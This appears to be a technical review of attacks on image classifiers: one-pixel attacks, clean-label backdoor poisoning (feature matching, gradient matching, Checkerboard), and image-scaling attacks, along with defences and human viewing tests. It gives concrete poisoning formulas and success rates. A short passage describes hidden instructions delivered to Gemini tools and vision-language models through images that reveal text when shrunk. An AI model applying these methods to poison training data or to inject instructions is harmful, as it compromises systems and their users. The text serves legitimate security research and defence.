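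A pixel's influence also spreads inside the network. A 3 by 3 filter passes a changed pixel on to nine positions in the next layer, and a second such filter passes it on to 25. After six layers the change can reach 169 positions, which is 16.5% of a 32 by 32 image but only 0.3% of a 227 by 227 image. Real networks also shrink the image between layers, so these figures are only illustrative, but they show why a pixel tends to matter more in a small image.

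Vargas and Su (2019), in *Understanding the One-Pixel Attack*, measured this spread by feeding a network the original and altered images and comparing its responses at every layer. In a successful attack on a ResNet, the difference started as a dot and grew until it strongly affected more than a quarter of the last layer they plotted. But spreading alone doesn't decide the outcome. In one failed attack, the change spread just as strongly, yet the network's confidence in the right answer fell only from 100% to 99%. Averaged over 318 successes and 682 failures, the differences looked much the same, except that the successful pixels tended to lie nearer the centre of the image. A pixel therefore has to shift the network's responses in a direction that favours another class, however large the shift is.

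Vargas and Su also tested how precisely the attacker must choose the pixel. They first attacked 5,000 CIFAR-10 images, counting only those the network had classified correctly. The attack succeeded on 33% with the ResNet and 59% with LeNet, a much simpler network. They then applied each successful colour change to a different pixel of the same image. The change still worked 31% of the time on the ResNet and 33% on LeNet when moved to a random neighbour of the original pixel, but only 3% and 5% of the time when moved to a random position anywhere in the image. Neighbouring pixels mostly feed into the same filters, so Vargas and Su conclude that the weak point is a small region rather than an individual pixel.

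The success rate may be lower on ImageNet because a single pixel matters less in a larger image, but other differences could also explain it. AlexNet differs from the CIFAR-10 networks, and the search had to cover about 50 times as many positions with the same number of queries, so in some images it may have missed a pixel that would have worked.

### A test on cancer slides

The attack has also worked on a medical classifier. In *One-Pixel Attack Deceives Computer-Assisted Diagnosis of Cancer*, Korpihalkola, Sipola and colleagues (2020) attacked an IBM breast cancer detector that detects mitosis (dividing cells) in 64-by-64-pixel microscope images. They queried it over a web interface that returned a single score from 0 (normal tissue) to 1 (mitosis). They used only clear cases, with an original score of at least 0.9 for mitosis or at most 0.1 for normal tissue.

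The paper's main result is that 91% of attacks on mitosis images (3,407 of 3,749) pushed the score below 0.5. That total excludes another 1,594 attacks that stopped right after the first set of candidates because the candidates' scores hardly differed. These attacks failed, changing the score by only 0.06 on average. Including them lowers the success rate to 64% of all 5,343 images. The score fell below 0.05, a confident wrong answer, on 17% of all 5,343 images.

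Making the detector report mitosis in normal tissue was far harder. Of 80,725 searches, all but 205 stopped at once. Korpihalkola and colleagues report that 173 of the 205 raised the score above 0.5, but they also give a median final score of 0.31, and the two figures can't both be right. Even 173 successes would be only 0.2% of the images. The researchers suspect that the detector responds to large dark blobs, which one pixel cannot imitate.

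In 2,214 of the attacks on mitosis images, the pixel was pure yellow, and in most of the others it was close to yellow. Each search used 200 candidates and ran for an average of 44 generations, which took roughly 9,000 queries. An attacker who instead tried a yellow pixel at each of the 4,096 positions would need fewer than half as many queries and might do nearly as well.

### How the attack differs from a single-pixel backdoor

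A picture altered by a one-pixel attack can look identical to one carrying a single-pixel backdoor trigger, but the two methods require very different work from the attacker. Once a backdoor is in place, the attacker can put the same pixel into any number of pictures without querying the model. A one-pixel attack has to be run separately for each picture. It took an average of 16,000 queries per picture on the all convolutional network, so attacking 1,000 pictures would take 16 million queries to a system that reveals its probabilities.

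Backdoors also succeed more often. The grey and brown pixels in Tran and colleagues' backdoors produced the attacker's chosen class about 90% of the time on CIFAR-10, compared with 3% to 6% for a one-pixel attack on the original test set. The *TrojanZoo* comparison of clean and backdoored models showed that poisoning creates this difference.

The two attacks also need mostly different defences. Limiting the number of queries, or returning only the winning class, would hinder the search for a pixel but do nothing against a backdoor. Retraining on clean data removes the backdoor but still leaves the classifier open to the pixel search.

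### Later searches

Since 2017, researchers have mostly tried to reduce the number of queries an attack needs. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2022) replaced the population of candidates with a single solution. Their method, Sparse-RS, makes random changes to that solution and keeps those that help. For attacks limited to a few pixels and aimed at any wrong class, it outperformed all the earlier methods they tested on handwritten digits, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, including methods with full access to the network.

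*One Pixel Adversarial Attacks via Sketched Programs* (2023) describes OPPSLA, an attack that uses a set of training images to write a short program for a classifier. The program's rules determine which pixel changes to try first. OPPSLA often needed only a tenth as many queries as earlier attacks, and a program written for one classifier also works on others. These results weaken the argument that one-pixel attacks need too many queries to be practical, although every image still needs its own search.

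Some later methods work through an image one pixel at a time but are not one-pixel attacks. *GreedyPixel* (Wang, Chang and colleagues, 2025) goes through the pixels in order of importance, as estimated with a substitute model. At each pixel, it tries all eight combinations of raising or lowering the three colour values by a fixed amount and keeps the best. One pass over a CIFAR-10 image takes up to 8,192 queries and can change many pixels, so high success rates for this method don't show how well changing a single pixel works.

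### Repairing the pixel

An isolated pixel with an extreme colour is easy to smooth away. A median filter, for example, replaces each value with the middle one of the nine values in its 3 by 3 neighbourhood. If an attacker sets a pixel to 240 and its neighbours range from 98 to 105, the filter replaces the 240 with a value in that range. The filter also limits attackers who know about it, because changing one of nine values can move their median by only one place in the ranking. But it removes fine detail from every image, attacked or not.

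Researchers have therefore looked for ways to repair only the damaged spot. *A Comprehensive Review of One-Pixel Attack* (Morshed, Islam and colleagues, 2026) covers 32 studies, including several of these methods. One method removes noise only from patches it identifies as suspicious. It defeated 98.6% of one-pixel attacks on CIFAR-10, though it can also alter genuine features. Another recovers the original image by proximal-gradient optimisation, which can separate a regular picture from a few outlying values. It restored 98.7% accuracy in tests with the simple LeNet network, but users have to tune by hand how readily it treats a value as an outlier. A third, which reconstructs the image in three stages, maintained 92% accuracy. The three percentages measure different things on different networks, so they don't show which method is best.

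Morshed and colleagues describe a defence for the cancer detector that only flags suspicious images. It trains a network to reproduce ordinary slides and flags any image that differs too much from its reproduction. The method detected every attack but also flagged harmless blemishes, which could be a serious nuisance in a hospital.

Su and colleagues expected smoothing and similar filters to work about as well against their attack as against others that change few pixels. They objected that such checks take extra time, since the system must process and classify an image twice, and that slightly modified attacks had defeated many earlier defences. The second objection applies especially to learned repair methods. If the attacker's queries pass through the repair step, the search will favour pixels that survive it, and a trained denoiser offers no guarantee like the median filter's. High repair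 rates against attackers who didn't know about the defence may therefore overstate the protection.

### What remains untested

Morshed and colleagues found that the evidence comes overwhelmingly from convolutional networks and small images. Only four of the 32 studies used highly diverse data, and only two published their full code. Almost none included standardised tests on vision transformers, and none measured whether dividing an image into patches protects against a one-pixel change.

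In a transformer with patches of 16 by 16 pixels, the altered pixel is one of 256 in its patch, which may dilute its effect. But later layers combine information from all patches, so a disturbance in one can reach the rest. Deng and Zhou's search for effective pixels doesn't show which matters more in an unpoisoned transformer, since it covered only a poisoned one.

The review's comparisons are of limited help because its tables list together attacks that differ in network, dataset and goal. Morshed and colleagues warn against ranking methods by these figures. Some entries are also wrong or misleading. In one table, they credit the 59% result for LeNet to the original one-pixel paper instead of the later one by Vargas and Su, and describe the colour images of cancer slides as greyscale. They also repeat the 91% success rate for the cancer detector without counting the searches that stopped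 at once.

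## Can the poison survive a check of the labels?

An invisible trigger does not hide a wrong label, such as "dog" on a picture of a cat, and a reviewer can find such errors without checking every image. In *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks*, Tsipras, Turner and Mądry (2019) poisoned 100 of the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images. They then trained a separate classifier on 1,024 clean images and used it to find the labels that seemed least likely. About 20 of the 300 most suspicious images were poisoned, while a random sample of 300 would contain fewer than one poisoned image on average.

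Clean-label attacks poison only images that already belong to the target class. To make "dog" the target label, the attacker adds the trigger to pictures of dogs and leaves their labels alone. The difficulty is that the network can recognise the dogs without the trigger. The usual loss for an image is $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability the network gives to the image's label. Training pushes up that label's score $s$ with a strength of

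$$\frac{\partial \ln p}{\partial s} = 1-p.$$

A marked cat labelled "dog" might have a $p$ of 0.01, so the push is 0.99. If the network already recognises a marked dog with a $p$ of 0.98, the push is only 0.02, about a fiftieth as strong. The weights that respond to the trigger then grow little.

Tsipras and colleagues confirmed the problem with a visible black-and-white pattern in the corner of the image. About 75 poisoned images with wrong labels were enough for a very effective attack, but even 1,250 with correct labels, a quarter of the target class, gave a success rate above 50% for only one of the ten classes.

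### Making the images harder to recognise

Tsipras and colleagues lower $p$ by altering each image slightly before adding the trigger. One method uses a generative network to move the picture a fifth of the way towards another class. The other, which worked better, computes an adversarial change against a separately trained classifier. They limited this change to an L2 size of 300, about the same as changing every colour value by 5 levels, and found that all the images they inspected still fitted their labels. With the visible corner pattern, 75 such images gave a success rate above 50% for half the classes.

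They then made the pattern fainter, changing each value by only 16 levels, and repeated it in all four corners so that random cropping and flipping would not remove it. The attack now needed at least 300 poisoned images, or 0.6% of the training set. The attacker can use the same faint pattern on the trained model, but a full-strength one works much better. Wherever the faint pattern succeeded more than 20% of the time, the full-strength one succeeded nearly 100%.

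The network came to depend on the trigger. When Tsipras and colleagues measured the loss on the poisoned training images with the trigger removed, it stayed high throughout training, which means the network had not learned to recognise those images by their content.

Making images harder to recognise with a little random noise strengthened the attack, but heavy noise weakened it. Tsipras and colleagues suggest that the network learns only a weak link between trigger and label from a barely recognisable image, because the image has few other features to outweigh. When the attacker later uses the trigger, it has to outweigh the features of a clear image of something else. Adversarial changes add features of a wrong class to the training images, so the network has to learn a strong link during training.

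### A faint wave on part of one class

Barni, Kallas and Tondi (2019), in *A new Backdoor Attack in CNNs by training set corruption without label poisoning*, left the images recognisable and poisoned a much larger share of the target class. For traffic signs, they added the wave

$$v(i,j) = \Delta\sin\left(\frac{2\pi jf}{m}\right)$$

to the value in row $i$ and column $j$ of an image $m$ pixels wide. With $\Delta = 20$ and $f = 6$, this puts six pairs of light and dark vertical bands across the image, none of which changes a value by more than 20 levels. Barni and colleagues describe the result as almost, though not perfectly, invisible. For handwritten digits, which have a plain dark background, they used a ramp that brightens gradually from left to right.

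The digit attack poisoned between 20% and 40% of the target class with a ramp that reached 30 levels. When the same ramp was used at test time, poisoning 20% gave success rates between 23% and 77%, depending on the target digit, and poisoning 40% gave rates between 69% and 91%. A stronger ramp at test time also helped here. With 30% of the 7s poisoned, increasing it from 30 to 80 levels raised the success rate for that target from 49% to 87%.

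With 20% of the target class poisoned, the attack's success rate on traffic signs ranged from 26% to 93% across four target signs and several trigger strengths. Each figure is an average over the seven classes, out of fifteen, that were easiest to attack, so the rate over all fifteen would be lower.

Poisoning too much of a class can expose the attack. If every picture of a dog in the training set carries the trigger, the network may learn to label a picture "dog" only when the trigger is present. When Tsipras and colleagues poisoned an entire class, the network misclassified all images of that class without the trigger, which any accuracy test would reveal.

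### Training images that never contain the trigger

An attacker can also keep the trigger out of the training set altogether. Saha, Subramanya and Pirsiavash (2019), in *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks*, start with a picture $t$ from the target class and a picture $\tilde{s}$ from another class with a small coloured patch pasted on it. They then search for a poisoned image $z$ that looks like the first picture but produces nearly the same internal features as the second:

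$$\min_z \|f(z)-f(\tilde{s})\|_2^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|z-t\|_\infty < 16.$$

Here $f$ gives the features in one of the network's later layers, and the limit keeps each pixel value within 16 levels of the original. The search uses many pictures and patch positions so that the backdoor works on new images. If the target class is "dog", $z$ looks like a dog and has the label "dog", but the features that reach the network's last layer resemble those of a cat with a patch. Training that layer to output "dog" for $z$ therefore also trains it to output "dog" for patched cats.

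In Saha and colleagues' main experiment, the victim retrained only the last layer of an AlexNet already trained on ImageNet, to distinguish two classes. They added 100 poisoned images to 800 ordinary ones from the target class. Accuracy on patched images from the other class fell from 98.7% to 43.7%, although the victim never trained on an image with the patch. An attack with visible patches and wrong labels reduced accuracy about as much, to 42.4%. With 20 classes, the hidden-trigger attack made the network choose the target class for 69.3% of patched images when they all came from one particular class, but for only 30.7% when they could come from any class.

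The method depends on $f$ staying the same. In tests by Saha and colleagues, accuracy on patched images was 50.4% when the victim retrained only the last layer. It rose to 64.6% when they matched features in an earlier layer and let the victim retrain the three layers after it. A network trained from scratch learns different features altogether.

Souri, Fowl and colleagues (2021), in *Sleeper Agent*, designed an attack for that case. They match gradients, the directions in which training would change the weights, instead of features. Let $g_{\text{train}}$ be the gradient of the ordinary loss on the poisoned images with their correct labels. Let $g_{\text{adv}}$ be the gradient of the attacker's loss, which is low when the network gives patched images the target label. One training step of size $\eta$ on the poisoned images changes the attacker's loss by approximately

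$$-\eta\; g_{\text{adv}}\cdot g_{\text{train}}.$$

If the two gradients point in similar directions, this number is negative, and the victim's ordinary training also serves the attacker. Souri and colleagues therefore adjust the poisoned images to minimise

$$1 - \frac{g_{\text{train}}\cdot g_{\text{adv}}}{\|g_{\text{train}}\|\,\|g_{\text{adv}}\|}.$$

The attacker has to compute the gradients on a substitute network, whose weights soon differ from the victim's. Souri and colleagues reduce the mismatch by retraining the substitute on the poisoned images several times during the search. They also poison the images with the largest gradients, since these affect training most. On CIFAR-10, these two steps raised the attack's success rate from 34% to 85.3%, with 1% of the training set poisoned and pixel values changed by up to 16 levels. The success rate is the share of patched images from one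 class that the victim classifies as one chosen label.

The attack's success rate depends heavily on the attacker's resources. It was 24.7% with 50 poisoned images instead of 500, and 37.3% with a limit of 8 levels. When the victim used a different design from the attacker's, the rate averaged about 30% if the attacker prepared the images on a single ResNet-18, and 54% if the attacker used a mixture of designs that excluded the victim's. On ImageNet, poisoning 0.05% of the images gave a rate of 44%.

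Souri and colleagues also tested the two earlier methods on networks trained from scratch. The feature-matching attack averaged 4.1%. The method of Tsipras and colleagues averaged 3.7%, but its pattern was made fainter to meet the 16-level limit.

Both hidden-trigger attacks need a visible patch in use, which could give the attacker away at a checkpoint with a guard.

### Turning a picture into noise

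In *Invisible Poison*, Ning, Li and colleagues train a network to convert a trigger picture into an image that looks like random noise but produces similar features in the early layers of a standard classifier, at nearly three times the strength. Different networks tend to have similar early layers, so the attacker doesn't need to know the victim's design. The attacker blends the noise into training pictures from the target class at a ratio of 0.5.

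On a set of ten ImageNet classes, the attack succeeded 97.2% of the time with 1% of the training set poisoned and 94.3% of the time with 0.5%, using the same noise to trigger the backdoor in both cases. Ning and colleagues say the noise escapes human inspection, but at a ratio of 0.5 it can change a value by up to 127 levels, so this claim needs testing with people.

When images containing the noise were displayed on a screen and photographed, the attack succeeded less than 9% of the time. For attacks through a camera, Ning and colleagues computed a patterned patch that produces similar features to the noise. A printed patch covering 1% of the image succeeded 80.2% of the time. An attacker who submits image files can therefore use noise both to poison the training data and to trigger the backdoor, but an attack through a camera needs a visible patch.

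### A checkerboard from a formula

The attacks so far either need a lot of poison or a long computation on a substitute network. Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Checkerboard*, avoid both with a pattern they derive from a general property of photographs. They look for the pattern that stands out most from the natural variation between images, by maximising

$$\delta^\top \Sigma^{-1}\delta,$$

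where $\delta$ is the pattern and $\Sigma$ describes how pixel values vary together in natural images. The expression is large if the pattern changes images in ways that they rarely differ on their own.

The attacker doesn't know $\Sigma$, so Yang and colleagues assume only that neighbouring pixels tend to be alike. Apart from a term that rewards large values everywhere, the task is then to choose a number $g_i$ between −1 and 1 for each pixel so as to maximise

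$$\sum_{\text{neighbours } i,j}(g_i-g_j)^2.$$

A pair contributes at most 4, when one pixel is +1 and the other is −1. A checkerboard of single pixels reaches this maximum for every horizontal and vertical pair. The attacker brightens and darkens alternate pixels by a fixed amount, and needs no data or substitute network to design the pattern.

The experiments show that a network will learn the pattern, which the derivation alone doesn't. On CIFAR-10, 20 poisoned images with changes of 10 levels gave a 95.7% success rate, and a single poisoned image gave 74.4%. An unpoisoned network gave the target label to 5.2% of images with the checkerboard. A random arrangement of light and dark pixels with the same strength and L2 size succeeded only 4.2% of the time with 20 poisoned images. The difference shows how much the natural variation in photographs matters.

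With the same 20 images and 10-level limit, the attacks by Tsipras, Barni, Souri, Ning and their colleagues each succeeded less than 1% of the time. The original papers used more poison or larger changes, so this comparison applies to very small budgets rather than to the methods in general.

Checkerboard needs far more poison on larger photographs. On a 100-class subset of ImageNet, it succeeded 83.8% of the time with pixel changes of 16 levels and 520 poisoned images, which made up 0.4% of the training set but 40% of the target class. With 460 poisoned images, the rate fell to 59.2%. Checkerboard also worked less well on a small vision transformer trained on CIFAR-10 than on the convolutional networks, succeeding 35.8% of the time with 20 poisoned images.

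The two shares differ in this way for every clean-label attack that draws its poison from one class. The table gives the share of the target class in one experiment for each attack, and in two for Checkerboard.

| Attack | Share of target class poisoned | Trigger in training | Trigger in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harder images, Tsipras and colleagues | 6% | Faint corner pattern | Faint, or visible for higher success |
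| Ramp on digits, Barni and colleagues | 20–40% | Faint | Faint, or stronger for higher success |
| Feature matching, Saha and colleagues | 11% | Absent | Visible patch |
| Gradient matching, Souri and colleagues | 10% | Absent | Visible patch |
| Noise, Ning and colleagues | 10% | Disguised as noise | Noise in files, visible patch for cameras |
| Checkerboard, Yang and colleagues | 0.4% on CIFAR-10, 40% on ImageNet subset | Faint | Faint |

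### Other ways past the labels

Recent work extends clean-label attacks to active learning and to training sets that include artificial images. In active learning, a model picks the images that would be most useful to label, and human annotators label them. The attacker has no control over those labels, so *Selection-Based Vulnerabilities* (2025) adapts clean-label methods to that setting. For artificial images, *Invisible Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks for Generative Data Augmentation* (2026) describes an attack that inserts the trigger into the internal representation of Stable Diffusion, an image generator, instead of into the finished pictures.

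The reverse approach changes labels but leaves every image untouched, so the trigger has to come from something the images already contain. *Breaking the Stealth-Potency Trade-off in Clean-Image Backdoors with Generative Trigger Optimization* (2025) reports a test of such an attack against CleanLab, a program that uses a model's predictions to find likely labelling errors. The false labels received confidence scores as high as those of many correct ones, and CleanLab did not isolate them. A person comparing the images with their labels might still notice the errors.

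### Images that change when software shrinks them

An image-scaling attack gets around the label check by showing the reviewer and the network different pictures. Classifiers usually need images of a fixed size, so software shrinks larger photographs first. Suppose it shrinks a photograph from 2,240 by 2,240 pixels to 224 by 224, keeping one pixel from each 10 by 10 block. The network receives 1% of the original pixels. An attacker who changes just those pixels controls the whole small image, but a person looking at the full-size photograph still sees the original picture because the other 99% are unchanged.

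With $S$ for the picture the reviewer should see and $T$ for the one the network should receive, the attacker looks for a small change $\Delta$ such that

$$\mathrm{scale}(S+\Delta) \approx T.$$

*Backdooring and Poisoning Neural Networks with Image-Scaling Attacks* (2020) applies this to training data. For example, $S$ could be a dog and $T$ a cat with a visible trigger, in a file labelled "dog". A reviewer who opens the file sees a correctly labelled dog, but the network trains on a mislabelled cat. The attacker can therefore use an ordinary wrong-label backdoor and avoid the difficulties of a clean-label attack. A reviewer who looks at the images after the software has shrunk them will see the poison.

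The attack doesn't depend on the classifier, as Quiring, Klein and colleagues (2020) point out in *Adversarial Preprocessing*, but it does depend on the resizing method and the final image size. *Seeing is Not Believing* (2019) reports successful attacks on image services from Microsoft Azure, Aliyun, Baidu and Tencent, even though the services hid both details.

Resizing methods that use every pixel equally remove the weakness, because averaging dilutes a change to one pixel, as it does a single-pixel trigger. To control the small image, the attacker would have to change whole blocks of pixels, which would alter the full-size picture too. *Downscaling Attack and Defense* (2020) found that only some of the resizing methods in popular machine-learning software were vulnerable by default. Turning on antialiasing, which smooths an image before shrinking it, stopped the attacks tested in the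 paper and reduced performance by only a couple of per cent.

Several AI products still used vulnerable resizing in 2025, including Google's Gemini command-line tool, Vertex AI Studio and Google Assistant. The security company Trail of Bits showed in *Weaponizing image scaling against production AI systems* (2025) that images could reveal hidden instructions when these products shrank them. These attacks targeted finished models, so they don't show how common the weakness is in software that prepares training data.

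The amount of shrinking also matters. In *Scale-Induced Semantic Shift in Visual Prompt Injection Against VLMs and Web Agents*, Zhao, Ji and colleagues (2026) made images whose hidden text AI models could read only after extreme shrinking. Their attack succeeded 58.8% of the time on average across four commercial models, but only 17.7% of the time at 128 by 128 pixels and 6.9% at 224 by 224, a common input size for image classifiers.

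## Can people see the changes?

Most researchers who call a change "invisible" rely on a quality score that compares the altered image with the original. A program can compute this score for thousands of images in seconds, but a good score doesn't guarantee that people will miss the change. A few researchers have also shown the images to people and counted how many alterations they noticed.

### What the quality scores measure

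The peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), introduced earlier, is the L2 measure adjusted for the size of the image. For an image with $n$ colour values and a change $\delta$, it is

$$\mathrm{PSNR} = 20\log_{10}\frac{255\sqrt{n}}{\|\delta\|_2}.$$

Higher scores mean smaller changes. Like L2, PSNR doesn't depend on how the changes are arranged.

The structural similarity index, or SSIM, was designed to come closer to human judgement. It compares two images $x$ and $y$ one small window at a time:

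$$\mathrm{SSIM} = \frac{(2\mu_x\mu_y+c_1)(2\sigma_{xy}+c_2)}{(\mu_x^2+\mu_y^2+c_1)(\sigma_x^2+\sigma_y^2+c_2)}.$$

Here $\mu$ is the average value in the window, $\sigma^2$ is the variance, and $\sigma_{xy}$ is the covariance, which is high when the two windows have the same pattern of light and dark. The constants $c_1$ and $c_2$, usually about 6.5 and 58.5, keep the fraction stable when the other numbers are near zero. The score for the whole image is the average over all windows, and identical images score 1.

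The table gives both scores for a single dot and for a slight brightening of the whole image. The SSIM figures are for a plain grey image with every pixel at 100, using windows of 8 by 8 pixels.

| Change | Image size | PSNR | SSIM |
|---|---|---|---|
| One pixel, by 150 in each channel | 32 by 32 | 34.7 dB | 0.91 |
| Every value, by 4 | 32 by 32 | 36.1 dB | 0.999 |
| One pixel, by 150 in each channel | 224 by 224 | 51.6 dB | 0.999 |
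| Every value, by 4 | 224 by 224 | 36.1 dB | 0.999 |

On the small image, the two changes have nearly the same PSNR, but one is a bright dot on a grey background and the other is a barely lighter grey. By PSNR, the dot is by far the smaller change on the large image, because the same dot is averaged over 49 times as many pixels, but a person could still see it.

SSIM works better on the small image because it reflects how well the texture hides the dot. A window containing the dot scores only about 0.14, while the same dot in a busy texture, where pixel values have a spread of 60, would score about 0.95. But on the large image, so few windows contain the dot that the average is again 0.999.

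PSNR can also exaggerate a change. Moving a whole photograph sideways by one pixel leaves it looking the same, but if neighbouring values typically differ by 15 levels, the PSNR is about 25 dB, much worse than for the dot. PSNR similarly exaggerates slight warps such as WaNet's, which move edges without adding anything to the picture.

A third score, learned perceptual image patch similarity (LPIPS), measures how differently a trained neural network responds to the two images. It compares the responses at several layers and weights the differences to match people's judgements of which images look alike. A score of 0 means no difference. Because LPIPS relies on a network, a change designed to disturb networks may affect the score more than it affects a human viewer.

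### Trained viewers and traffic signs

Nguyen and Tran tested whether people could spot images altered by their warping attack, WaNet. They picked 25 German traffic-sign images at random, made an altered copy of each and mixed the copies with the originals. Forty people learned how the attack works and what its traces look like, then judged whether each of the 50 images was genuine. Nguyen and Tran repeated the test for four older attacks and collected 2,000 answers for each. Doan and colleagues ran the same kind of test with 40 trained viewers for LIRA, which adds generated noise of at most 1.3 levels.

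Both papers report how often viewers were wrong. The table converts those figures into the share of images that viewers called altered. ReFool is an attack that adds a fake reflection, as if the photo had been taken through glass.

| Attack | Altered images called altered | Genuine images called altered | Difference (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visible patch | 91.3% | 6.1% | 85.2 |
| Blended picture | 98.6% | 10.1% | 88.5 |
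| Wave of light and dark bands | 97.3% | 2.6% | 94.7 |
| Reflection (ReFool) | 97.7% | 13.1% | 84.6 |
| Warp (WaNet) | 61.4% | 17.4% | 44.0 |
| Generated noise (LIRA) | 39.2% | 40.0% | −0.8 |

The difference between the second and third columns shows whether viewers could tell altered images from unaltered ones. The second column alone is not enough, because someone who called every image altered would score 100% there without seeing any changes.

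By this measure, the noise was invisible under the conditions of the test. Viewers judged genuine images to be altered about as often as they did images that had been altered. With 1,000 answers of each kind, a gap of about 2 points would be normal by chance, so the gap of 0.8 points is no evidence that they could see the noise. Doan and colleagues had to amplify the noise by a factor of 500 to make it visible in their illustrations, compared with a factor of 2 for the warp.

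People could detect the warp fairly well. Viewers called 61.4% of the warped images altered, compared with only 17.4% of genuine images. If they had been guessing, the two rates would have been about the same. Nguyen and Tran conclude that people can't detect the warp, and describe the viewers' 38.6% error rate on warped images as not far from the 50% expected from random guessing. That conclusion is too strong, although the warp is much harder to see than the four older triggers. The most frequently detected images included a round sign that was no longer quite round and a sign with a slightly curved edge.

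Trained viewers recognised the wave of bands nearly every time, although Barni and colleagues had called this trigger almost invisible. Nguyen and Tran don't state the strength of the bands or the blend ratio, so it's hard to know how far this result applies to fainter versions. The near-perfect detection of blended pictures therefore doesn't show that people would notice the weakest cartoon blend in Chen and colleagues' face-recognition experiment, which changed pixel values by at most about 5 levels.

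The last two rows, for the warp and the noise, may also come from different viewers and different signs, which weakens the comparison. For the warp and three of the four older attacks, Doan and colleagues report the same percentages as Nguyen and Tran, to the first decimal place, so they probably copied them instead of repeating the tests. They give no figures for the fourth, the wave of bands. The gap between the warp and the noise is large enough that a difference in viewers and signs is unlikely to reverse their order.

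### One pixel, but a large change

The case for calling a one-pixel attack invisible is that it alters so few pixels. Su and colleagues used the number of altered pixels to measure how noticeable an attack is, and placed no limit on how much the pixel could change. In successful attacks, the average change per colour channel ranged from 123 levels on one of the CIFAR-10 networks to 158 on AlexNet, or roughly 50% to 60% of the full range. On a small image, this usually leaves a distinct dot. The dot is harder to find on the larger ImageNet photographs, and Su and colleagues' illustrations circle the altered pixels in red.

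*Sparse and Imperceivable Adversarial Attacks* (2019) describes attacks that minimise the number of changed pixels as tests of "failure of pixels or large localized changes", such as dirt on a windscreen. That description fits one-pixel attacks better than "imperceptible" does, because they usually need a strong change to work. Alatalo, Sipola and Kokkonen (2022), in *Detecting One-Pixel Attacks Using Variational Autoencoders*, report that small colour changes often failed to change a cancer detector's output. In Korpihalkola and colleagues' attacks on the same detector, most of the altered pixels were yellow or close to it, which would stand out on a typical pink and purple tissue slide.

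Park, Yeon and colleagues (2025), in *Practical Adversarial Attacks Imperceptible to Humans in Visual Recognition*, tested whether people notice adversarial changes to images. They gave 107 volunteers a short introduction to adversarial attacks, then asked them in an online form whether each of 105 CIFAR-10 images looked like an adversarial example. The set contained 15 normal images, 15 with one changed pixel, 15 with shifted hue and saturation, and 60 made with the researchers' own method. That method picks a pixel at random, finds all pixels of similar colour and gives them a single new colour close to the old one.

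| Images | Called adversarial |
|---|---|
| Normal | 11.5% |
| One changed pixel | 42.7% |
| Shifted hue and saturation | 39.7% |
| Similar colours replaced | 17.3–27.7% |

People flagged fewer than half of the images with one changed pixel, but that was almost four times as often as they flagged normal images. Park and colleagues report this as a 57.3% success rate in deceiving humans. A perfectly invisible attack would have scored about 88.5%, because that is how often people accepted normal images. Park and colleagues' own method, which can change many pixels, came close, with a best score of 82.7%. A moderate change to a whole patch of similar colour was therefore harder to notice than a strong change to one pixel.

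The pixel search in this study was limited to 100 attempts per image, compared with up to 40,000 in the original attack, which left little chance to refine the colour. A longer search could look for a less conspicuous colour. *OPA2D* (Nguyen-Son, Thao and colleagues, 2021) describes an attack designed to keep the new colour close to the original. Morshed and colleagues report in their review that this attack reduced the colour distance by 20%. That would reduce a change of 150 levels to 120, which is still large.

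The review also gives a "human detection rate" of 81% for OPA2D in one table and a detection figure of 49.41% in another, without explaining the difference. Most likely, participants recognised the earlier one-pixel attack about 81% of the time and the new version about 49% of the time. If so, the review misreads the 81% by listing it among the strengths of a defence. It doesn't give the number of participants or the question they answered, so these figures can't be compared directly with the 42.7% from Park and colleagues. Still, both studies suggest that people notice many one-pixel attacks on small images.

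*Attacking convolutional neural network using differential evolution* describes an attack that spreads the change over five pixels and penalizes strong changes in its search. According to the paper, viewers would notice few or none of these pixels, but this is a judgement from example images rather than a viewing test.

### How the viewing conditions matter

Enlarging an image makes a single altered pixel much easier to see. On a screen with 100 pixels per inch, a CIFAR-10 image at its original size is about 8 millimetres wide, and the altered pixel is a quarter of a millimetre wide. Enlarged ten times, the pixel becomes a square 2.5 millimetres wide, or a blurred spot if the software smooths images as it enlarges them. Enlargement can also expose a fine watermark, because people see moderately coarse patterns better than very fine ones.

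None of the three papers that fully describe the test reports how large the images were on screen or whether people could zoom in. Park and colleagues' participants used an online form, so the size probably varied. Nguyen and Tran calculated the PSNR and LPIPS of their example warps at 224 by 224 pixels, although their traffic-sign classifier used 32-by-32 images. If the signs in the viewing test were also larger than 32 by 32, they may have shown curved edges that would be hard to make out at that size.

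Changes are much easier to see when a person can compare an image with its original. Switching quickly between the two makes even a slight warp look like movement, and subtracting one from the other reveals any change. The traffic-sign tests allowed a less direct comparison, since each original was somewhere in the same set as its altered copy, whereas no picture appeared twice in Park and colleagues' survey. Someone reviewing a training set usually has no originals, but could look for them if the images come from a public collection.

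The result also depends on how researchers ask the question. Google DeepMind (2024) describes an experiment in which people saw two altered versions of the same picture, such as a vase of flowers, and chose which looked more like a cat. One version was designed to make a classifier answer "cat" and the other "truck". People typically felt their choice was arbitrary, but they picked the "cat" version more often than chance, even when no pixel had changed by more than 2 levels. The experiment didn't test whether people could detect an attack, but it does mean that a change can affect what people see without their noticing it. People's failure to spot LIRA's noise in a yes-or-no test therefore doesn't prove that the noise had no effect on them.

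The effect of viewers' training is harder to assess, because none of these tests compared trained viewers with untrained ones. The traffic-sign viewers had studied each attack, while the volunteers in the 2025 survey knew only the general idea. A reviewer who isn't expecting an attack would probably notice less than either group, though a security analyst looking for a known trigger might notice more.

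### Reviewing a whole dataset

In the viewing tests, half of the traffic signs and 90 of the 105 images in the 2025 survey were altered. In a poisoned dataset, the share of altered images may be 1% or less, in which case most of the images a reviewer flags will be harmless.

Suppose a reviewer examines all 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images, of which 500 are warped, and does as well as Nguyen and Tran's viewers did on traffic signs. The reviewer would flag 307 of the poisoned images and 8,613 of the 49,500 clean ones, so only about 3% of the flagged images would be poisoned. With a visible patch, the reviewer would flag about 457 poisoned images and 3,020 clean ones. Because the patches all look the same, the reviewer could then quickly find them by checking the flagged images again. The slightly bent edges left by a warp differ from image to image and are much harder to recognise as a group.

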